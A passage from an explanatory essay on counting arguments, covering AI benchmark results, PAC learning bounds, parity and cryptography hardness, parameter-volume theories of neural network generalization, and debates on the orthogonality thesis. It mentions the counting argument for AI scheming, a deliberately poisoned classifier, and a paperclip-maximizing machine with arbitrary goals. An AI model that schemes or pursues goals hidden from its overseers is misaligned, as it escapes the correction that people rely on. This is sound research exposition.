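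*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (August 2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Brute search might seem likelier to produce counterexamples, since a program can generate candidates and test them. Proofs also allow feedback that Levinthal's random chain lacks. A mathematician or a program can split a theorem into smaller claims and check each one separately, before knowing whether the whole plan will work.

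### Looking at pictures

Models of the same generation still fail some tasks with very few possible answers. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Someone who guessed a whole number from zero to ten at random would be right one time in eleven, far better odds than a blind search for a proof would have.

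The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and at least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, and the five averaged 86%. Even a model with a 99% chance of success on every try would meet that standard only 85% of the time. The errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects.

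Across 19 types of question, models tended to be more accurate on the types where people were less accurate (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. People and models did not answer exactly the same questions, and Kelly and colleagues had picked questions that at least one model got wrong, so only the order of the types by accuracy can be compared.

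Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, when he wrote that computers could more easily play checkers like an adult than see like a one-year-old. No single count of possibilities accounts for it. The mug question has few possible answers but an enormous number of possible images, because a one-megapixel colour picture can take more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms. Whether the same picture shows day or night is a much easier question, even though it involves just as many possible images.

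Whether a model can reason its way to the answer seems to matter more. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent success fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. A model that has misread a picture can think for longer without getting any new information about it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on questions about everyday scenes to errors of perception and only 5% to errors of abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about things the picture implies but doesn't show.

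Models are particularly weak at counting. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 62% of counting questions in all three runs, compared with 16% of questions overall. Those figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and came first in 11 of the test's 21 abilities.

Models already do better than people on other visual tasks. On *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 94% of questions about relative position right and people got 87%. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, the model got 86% and people got 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

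## When the number of hypotheses limits learning

Theorists have proved that the number of hypotheses can limit learning. Hypotheses are the candidate rules that a learner might end up with, such as rules for telling spam from other email. Depending on the problem, a vast number of hypotheses can make learning only slightly harder or make it infeasible.

### How examples rule out wrong hypotheses

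Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of hypotheses, one of which is always right. It sees *m* random examples with correct answers and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. We want its choice to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, and we accept a chance δ that this fails. *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) gives the standard bound on the number of examples, which takes four steps to derive:

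1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of fitting one random example is less than 1 − ε.
2. Its chance of fitting all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*).
3. There are at most |*H*| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × *e*^(−ε*m*).
4. This is no more than δ if *m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

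If there are 2^1,000,000 hypotheses, a number with 301,030 digits, and ε and δ are both 0.01, the natural logarithm of the number of hypotheses is about 693,147 and that of 1/δ is about 4.6. The learner therefore needs about 69 million examples, which many companies have.

Only the logarithm of the number of hypotheses matters, because each example rules out a share of the bad ones, however many there are. With ε at 0.01, every 69 examples at least halve the expected number of bad hypotheses that survive, so doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 69 examples. Each extra dial on Simon's clicking safe likewise added only a small number of trials.

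The count can also greatly overestimate how many examples are needed. A rule that calls a patient feverish above some cut-off temperature has infinitely many possible cut-offs, so the formula gives no useful answer. Yet about 530 examples are enough for the same guarantee, because the learner can go badly wrong only if no example falls just above the true cut-off or none falls just below it. For infinite sets, theorists replace ln |*H*| with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way (1 for cut-offs).

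The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. Even there, a rule that is right 99% of the time may fail on every case of some rare kind, much as KataGo failed on rings of stones that seldom came up in its training. The bound also gives only how many examples are enough, not how much computation it takes to find a good rule, and a program that tested 2^1,000,000 hypotheses one at a time would never finish.

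### Weights instead of a count

The proof treats all hypotheses alike, but it doesn't have to. Before seeing any data, give each hypothesis *h* a weight *P*(*h*), so that the weights add up to at most 1. Statisticians call such a weighting a prior. Now allow each hypothesis a share δ × *P*(*h*) of the total chance of failure. The shares add up to at most δ, and the same steps give the guarantee for any *h* that fits the examples, provided that

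*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)).

If every rule has the same weight, 1/|*H*|, the result is the original formula. But suppose the correct rule, one of the 2^1,000,000, has a weight of 2^−1,000, and the learner picks the heaviest rule that fits. The learner then needs about 70,000 examples instead of 69 million, although the number of hypotheses hasn't changed.

Not every rule can get this saving at once, because at most 2^1,000 hypotheses can have a weight that large. Nearly all the others get a worse guarantee. Whereas each measure in Bertrand's chord problem gave a different answer, every prior here gives a true guarantee, but the guarantee is useful only if the prior favours rules that turn out to fit the data.

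Many learners make mistakes on their training data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a version of the bound that covers these learners. Error on new cases exceeds error on the training data by at most the square root of (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*m*). Lowering this limit to one percentage point takes much more data, about 3.5 billion examples with equal weights and 3.5 million with a weight of 2^−1,000.

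### No free lunch

Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of ten possible inputs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules. After a learner has seen seven of the answers, eight rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the other three. Averaged over those eight rules, any set of predictions gets half of the unseen answers right.

David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a set of options, any two methods that never test the same option twice do equally well. A program that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones, because in most of these assignments an option's score is unrelated to its neighbours'.

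Another version of the theorem doesn't average over problems. The textbook chapter *Statistical Learning Theory* states that for any learner that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. The finite-class bound is consistent with this. With *N* possible inputs there are 2^*N* rules, so at ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 69 examples per possible input, which leaves nothing to predict.

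Goldblum and colleagues accept these theorems but argue that they have little bearing on real problems. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. There are few short programs, so at most one string in 2⁹⁹ can be compressed by 100 bits. If the answers are drawn uniformly at random, the data will therefore almost certainly have no pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues prove that no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on large enough sets of such data.

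Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of real tables and two standard image collections, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. Most sets of labels shrank far below the size of random ones, even counting the bits needed to describe the network. Networks designed for images also learned from tables about advertising clicks and airline delays that the researchers had rearranged as images. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did language models with random weights.

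This is a convincing reply to anyone who cites no free lunch theorems to argue that every task needs a learner designed for it. The same preference for simple patterns can work across many tasks if those tasks have such patterns. But a rule with a short description may still be very hard to find.

### Parity, where the count limits the search

A parity rule tests whether the number of ones at *k* secret positions in a string of *n* bits is odd. With 100 bits and ten secret positions, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible rules. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 51 examples, there is a 99% chance that only the correct rule still fits.

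Finding that rule is much harder. A guess with nine of the ten positions right matches the correct answer half the time, as often as a guess with none right, because the bit it leaves out can flip the answer, as in Nim.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a way to prove how hard this is for a large class of learners, those that make only statistical queries and never look at single examples. A statistical query asks for an average over the data, such as how often a guess is right, and the answer has a small error. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 1994 that the number of queries needed grows with the number of hypotheses that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Parity rules are all completely uncorrelated, so the number of queries needed to learn them grows with the total number of parity rules.

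The reason is that no query can be strongly correlated with many parity rules at once. The squares of a query's correlations with all the rules add up to at most 1, so at most 100 rules can have a correlation above 0.1. If answers may be off by 0.1, a query can rule out as few as 100 candidates. Ruling out 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates can therefore take about 170 billion queries, although 51 examples contain enough information to identify the rule.

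Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. Because it also relies on averages, it faces a similar limit when the data are noisy. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 types of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits (*n*) with two to four secret positions (*k*). With a suitable learning rate, every type solved every version in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of training steps scaled roughly as a fixed power of *n*^*k*, which for a given *k* is roughly proportional to the number of possible rules. In Hex, by contrast, no fixed power of the number of board positions predicted training compute well.

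The networks learned gradually rather than by blind guessing. A blind search is most likely to succeed at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. They traced the learning to a slight difference in the gradient between the secret positions and the others, which training amplifies. For most of the run, this progress doesn't show up in the network's accuracy. The limit still applies, because detecting such a faint difference takes a great deal of computing. On longer strings, training time rose even faster than the fitted power.

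Other methods avoid the limit if the data contain no errors. Each example is then an equation about which positions matter, and a computer can solve a hundred such equations in about a million steps using the elimination method taught in school algebra. This method fails if a few of the answers are wrong. As of December 2025, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), nobody had an algorithm for noisy parities that was substantially faster than *n*^*k* steps. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) cites evidence that a related problem is nearly exponentially hard in some ranges.

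Showing the learner part of the working also makes parity much easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one bit can turn a three-position parity into a two-position one. For a string of length *L*, this reduces the number of examples needed from at least about *L*² to about *L*.

### Secret keys

Cryptographers try to create this kind of difficulty. AES, a widely used cipher, has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Two short blocks of text and their encrypted versions are normally enough to identify the key. But a key with 127 of its 128 bits right gives output that looks as scrambled as a completely wrong key's. Trying half the keys at a billion billion per second would take about five trillion years.

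That estimate assumes that nobody has a better method than trying keys. A newspaper letter-substitution puzzle has 26 factorial possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, one for each way to rearrange the alphabet. Readers solve these puzzles with a pencil because a partly correct key produces partly readable text. DES, the old US government encryption standard, has 7 × 10¹⁶ keys, billions of times fewer. Yet to break a DES message in 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had to build a machine that tried keys for more than two days.

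So the number of keys sets an upper limit on the attacker's work, and the least work needed could be anywhere below that limit. In the forum thread *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Westerbaan (2023) wrote that cryptographers design codes "with the hope" that breaking them takes a minimum amount of computing, and that they have been wrong before. He added that some problems may have no shortcut, in which case even future AI wouldn't help.

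AI has since found several shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. According to The Hacker News (2026), this cut the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against the larger versions. The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, but this doesn't affect AES as people use it.

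On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", even while the number of keys seemed reassuring.

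### Structure in lattices

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker sees a description of the grid and a point slightly off it, and has to find the nearby grid point. In a structured lattice, unlike a generic one, the description repeats a pattern, which makes keys shorter and calculations faster.

Attackers had gained little from the pattern. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore it and treat structured lattices as if they were generic. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes a similar statement from the official security analysis of Kyber, the system behind the US encryption standard ML-KEM. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had worried for years that the pattern might make a clever attack possible. In *Now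 It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking why people didn't just accept larger keys in return for a problem "less likely to admit some clever algorithm".

In November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm for quantum computers that does exploit the pattern. If *n* is the size of each repeating block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time grows as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth. Ignoring all constants, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of steps from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹, while an exponential attack would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps.

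The constants matter a lot in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding blocks, which makes the new attack much slower.

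CIRG nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and recommends using the highest security level an application can support. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the result lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two major standards. Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. That seems right, though a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof.

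Theorists had relied on a similar assumption about logic problems. The task in 3-SAT is to find yes-or-no values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. There are 2^*n* combinations of values. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the hardest cases take exponential time, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's proof appears in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and has a computer-checked version.

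But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively whenever the input has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm makes no difference to any problem that anyone will ever run it on, even though the count gave the wrong growth rate for difficulty as inputs become arbitrarily large.

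### When to expect the count to matter

A large number of hypotheses may not be an obstacle if the data distinguish between them and partial progress gives the learner a signal.

If two hypotheses agree on every case the training data could include, neither more examples from the same source nor more computation can separate them. Which one the learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias. The prior in the weighted bound is one way to describe that bias, which may favour a rare kind of hypothesis over a common one.

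If the data do distinguish the hypotheses, how hard it is to find the right one depends largely on the feedback the learner gets. The clicks of Simon's safe made the search easier, as did the rewards that gave some long tasks a short effective horizon. But a learner that follows misleading feedback can do worse than one that guesses.

Whether there is a signal depends on the learner as well as the problem. Gaussian elimination solves parity problems that methods based on averages fail on, and the pattern in structured lattices was public for years before anyone found a fast quantum attack that used it. Theorists have proved that learners restricted to statistical queries have no efficient way to learn parity. Nobody has a comparable proof that AES or generic lattices resist every possible attack, so confidence in them comes from how many people have tried and failed to break them.

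## Counting neural networks by their share of parameter space

Trained neural networks usually do well on new data. Counting the functions, or input-output mappings, that a large network could learn would predict the opposite, because vastly more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new data than succeed. Critics of the counting argument for scheming use this failed prediction of overfitting as an analogy. Counting weight settings instead gives a much better prediction, though still an imperfect one.

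### Networks that can memorize anything

The classic demonstration of the puzzle is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings. The table shows results for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

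| Network | Weights | New images right, true labels | Training images right, random labels | New images right, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the 10% accuracy on new images is what guessing would give. The networks still memorized the training labels, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, a network memorized 95.20% of about a million random labels in 1,000 classes.

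Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any labelling of *n* examples, where each example is described by *d* numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough. All three networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

So the range of functions a network can represent doesn't explain why it generalizes, because that range was the same with true and random labels. Measures against overfitting don't explain it either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, a small part of its gain over the 10% expected from guessing. The three networks also have similar numbers of weights and fit the true labels perfectly, yet their accuracy on new images ranges from 52% to 86%.

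### Many weight settings, one function

A network's weights determine its function, meaning the answer it gives to each possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call this relation the parameter-function map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. A function's parameter volume is the share of all possible weight settings that give that function.

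For a very small network, we can work out these shares exactly. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and answers yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than zero. Draw *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* uniformly from −1 to 1. Two inputs allow 16 functions, so equal shares would be 3/48 each. The actual shares are:

| Functions | How many | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes; always no | 2 | 13/48 |
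| Ten others, such as "yes if *x*₁ is 1" | 10 | 2/48 |
| Yes only if both inputs are 1; no only if both are 1 | 2 | 1/48 |
| Yes if the inputs differ; yes if they match | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the network is trained on three of the four possible input pairs, all except the one where both inputs are 1, and the correct answer is no each time. Two functions fit these examples, "always no" and "yes only if both inputs are 1". Counting functions gives even odds on the fourth answer, but counting weight settings gives odds of 13 to 1 in favor of no, so a randomly drawn network that fits the examples will answer no on the fourth pair 93% of the time.

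But if the truth is "yes only if both inputs are 1", it will be wrong 93% of the time. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects more generally that explaining generalization by a bias towards simple functions assumes that simpler functions are better.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the volumes for a larger network, with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

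The *r*th most common function had a frequency of about 1/(88.7*r*), so by this formula the most common one takes up about 1% of all settings. If all functions had equal volumes, ten billion draws would be unlikely to produce any function twice. The formula also implies that volumes range over 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can confirm only about the first ten. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on complicated target functions, it generalized badly.

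### Does training favour the large volumes?

Volumes predict the result of training only if training tends to find functions in proportion to their volumes. The usual form of gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD's results with random draws in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

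They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, then recorded its answers to 100 new digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a network that large can fit the training data and still give any of them. Only about one set in 10²⁵ has three or fewer errors. A counting argument that treats every set as equally likely would predict around 50 errors.

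Mingard and colleagues repeated the training a million times and also took a million samples to estimate how random networks that fit the training data would behave. The random networks averaged 1.61 errors per 100 digits and the trained ones 1.88. The same few tens of sets of answers made up 90% of the results in both cases, so volume predicted both the error rate and the particular mistakes.

But nobody can find networks that fit 10,000 examples by drawing weights at random, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) avoided the approximation by sampling real networks. Its "guess and check" method chooses every weight at random, and repeats this until a network gets every training example right.

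Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data is very slow. If a random network labeled each example at random, fitting 32 examples with two classes would take about four billion draws on average. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Their network was LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with over 10,000 weights. They checked that some settings of these weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images. The networks they found by random drawing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

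Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. According to the hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more room, and the training method is secondary. However, they compared only networks with similar loss, a score that also reflects how clearly a network separates right answers from wrong ones. Without this restriction, SGD did much better than guessing, because most of the guessed networks only just fitted the data.

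### What the training method adds

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a flaw. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights produce confident answers, so the loss is near zero once the answers are right, and training practically stops.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7, using 16 examples. With large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new digits, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number leaves this network's answers unchanged. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the examples, it still improved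 nearly all of them.

This refutes the claim that the training method hardly matters, at least for small training sets. SGD finds the best networks even though they take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data. But random networks that fitted the 16 examples classified 82.8% of new digits correctly, far above the 50% expected from counting functions. On this task, volume accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, and SGD removes nearly four-fifths of the remaining errors.

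Volume didn't predict how the size of the network affected generalization. Wider networks generalized better when Peleg and Hein trained them with SGD, but not when they guessed the weights. Deeper networks generalized worse with guessing, and no better or worse with SGD. The effect of depth doesn't seem to be general, since *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

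Volume might matter more with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more and found that the most common well-fitting networks often generalized at least as well as those trained with SGD. Pakman and colleagues tested dataset sizes in between.

The study used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, which makes about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible networks. To estimate how many of these reach each level of accuracy, a program flips a few weights at a time and raises a level's penalty each time it visits that level. The penalties push the program towards levels it has rarely visited. Once it visits all levels about equally often, the penalties show how common each level is. Some runs took more than three weeks.

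The table gives the smallest network's accuracy on new handwritten digits. Guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. The "random" column shows the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training images.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

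Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on two sets of images, and in every case trained networks had a smaller advantage over random ones with 600 training images than with 30. The advantage with 600 was still between 5 and 14 percentage points, and the trend is less clear when error rates are compared as ratios. In the table, random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as ordinary gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The results fit the idea that data and architecture matter more as the training set grows, but they don't show that the training method stops mattering. The networks tested also had two-valued weights, unlike the ones people normally use.

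### The volume of one trained network

For a large network, nobody can draw weights until one fits, or list how common each accuracy is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a finished network instead and measure how much room there is around it:

1. Choose a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small set amount, and record the distance.
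3. Repeat for many directions and combine the distances into an estimate of the volume.
4. Weight that volume by the distribution from which the network's starting weights came, which turns it into a probability.

The third step is difficult because, in a space of *n* dimensions, volume grows as the *n*th power of distance. With a million weights, a direction that allows 1% more movement counts for about 10⁴³²¹ times as much volume. A few rare directions therefore make up almost all of the total, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them, so the estimate is in effect a lower bound and can be far too low. Scherlis and Belrose raised the estimate by sampling more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. They could identify these directions from records that a common training algorithm already keeps.

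For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing the trained network at random is one in 10^360,000,000. Random guessing would almost certainly never find it, but training did, because gradient descent gets feedback at every step, like Simon's burglar. So a network's share of parameter space is a very poor guide to how hard it is to find by training. It may still help predict which network training will find among the many that fit the data equally well.

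To test this, Scherlis and Belrose "poisoned" an image classifier with 3.4 million weights by training it to get the CIFAR-10 training images right while doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended with a smaller estimated volume than a normally trained version, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its volume was larger for much of training, but fell below the normal network's at around step 30,000, when the poisoned network's results on the separate set and on ordinary new images diverged sharply.

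The order was the same with and without the improved sampling, which is reassuring. But comparing two lower bounds is risky when either could be off by thousands of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how accurate the estimates are. They also think training probably does not pick networks exactly in proportion to volume, and they defend only weaker versions of the hypothesis.

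Even if the volume hypothesis is right, the best network doesn't necessarily take up the most volume. Training on more data usually produces a better network, which would also fit a smaller subset of that data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) considers why training on the subset alone never finds that network. Under the volume hypothesis, a possible reason is that other networks that fit the subset take up more of parameter space.

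### Volume depends on how people build the network

Not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave many kinds of network random weights and measured how complicated their functions were, for example by how rapidly the output varied with the input. Most current networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, or similar units. Practically all the random ReLU networks had simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. With some other kinds of unit, such as sine waves, the functions became much more complicated as depth and weight size increased. Width did not affect complexity.

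Connections that let a signal skip a layer also favoured simple functions, as did steps that rescale the signals within a layer. Engineers had adopted both of these common features largely because they made training work better, so the bias partly comes from decades of people keeping designs that worked well. A bias towards complicated functions can work better on some tasks. Teney and colleagues found this for modular arithmetic, in which small changes to the input change the answer, as they do in Nim.

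The training objective can also create a preference for simple functions. Many developers penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping the weights small favours functions that a short program can compute.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that none of this is unique to neural networks. For example, a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power can fit pure noise perfectly, but if the data lie near a simple curve, it uses mainly the low powers and predicts well. A Gaussian process, another standard statistical method, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly random labels. Wilson concludes that generalization never needed rethinking, since the older bounds that weight hypotheses by a prior already allowed for such cases. This is a fair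 reply to the claim that theory couldn't account for these results, but the bounds don't identify which prior describes a given network.

In their most telling example, Teney and colleagues designed a network to have no preference for simple functions. It outputs a sum of sine waves, and its weights set the strength and position of each wave. Random weights give something like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but they found it "practically useless". Drawing weights uniformly therefore predicts good generalization for one design and none for another, much as Bertrand got different answers from different ways of drawing chords "uniformly".

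Weight settings are thus no more natural to count than functions. Researchers prefer them because, in ordinary networks, random draws resembled the results of training. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, counting functions predicted 50 errors per 100 and counting weight settings predicted 1.6, while trained networks made 1.9. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, counting functions again predicted 50 and counting weight settings predicted 17, but properly initialized networks made fewer than 4. Researchers had to train the networks to learn that the prediction from weight settings was nearly right in the first experiment and more than four times the actual rate in the second.

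## Counting arguments about specifying human values

The best-known counting argument about AI is that human values are a tiny target in a vast space of possible goals. It comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. It combines three claims that people often conflate, though any of them could be true without the others: a capable AI could have almost any goal, human values take a great deal of information to describe, and training will fail to give an AI those values.

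### Almost any goal is possible

In a 2008 essay that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky asked readers to consider every mind that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, a number with 301 billion digits, and human minds are a tiny part of that space. A trillion bits is the size of a neural network with 62.5 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

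Yudkowsky used the number to warn against generalising about minds. He argued that a claim that all minds do something has 2^trillion chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. The warning is sensible, but the count doesn't establish it, because even an infinite space can contain nothing of a given kind. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers above two, and none of them is prime.

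The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim about possible goals the orthogonality thesis. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The best argument for this involves no counting. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained MIRI's ideas, imagines aliens who offer you a huge payment to make as many paperclips as possible. You could work out how to do this without caring about paperclips, and a machine that simply wanted paperclips could follow the same reasoning.

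Intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct such a goal, either. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe birdlike aliens who feel deeply that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. Humans who don't care how many stones a nest holds haven't made a mistake about prime numbers.

Gyges and many other critics accept the basic thesis as roughly correct but dispute the step from "possible" to "likely". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that alignment is extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares do distinguish the two claims in *Instrumental Convergence*, another of the book's supplements. They write that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal, and add that current methods can in practice produce an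 enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. This second claim needs evidence about training because it concerns the goals that training produces.

### How many bits do human values take?

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that human values take a lot of information to describe. In its example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. The device doesn't understand English, so you tell it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

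Each new rule still allows other disasters, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the dog, the neighbours and so on. Yudkowsky concluded that the shortest complete description of your judgements is finite but large, and that no wish that omits part of them is safe.

The example works because the device knows nothing. A firefighter would need only "my mother's in there". The length of the shortest program that produces something depends on what the computer running it already has. If *M* is a trained model and *V* is a description of someone's values, then

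length of *V* ≤ length of *M* + length of *V* given *M* + a small constant.

Once you have the model *M*, you need to specify only a short instruction, but specifying *M* itself may take a trillion bits.

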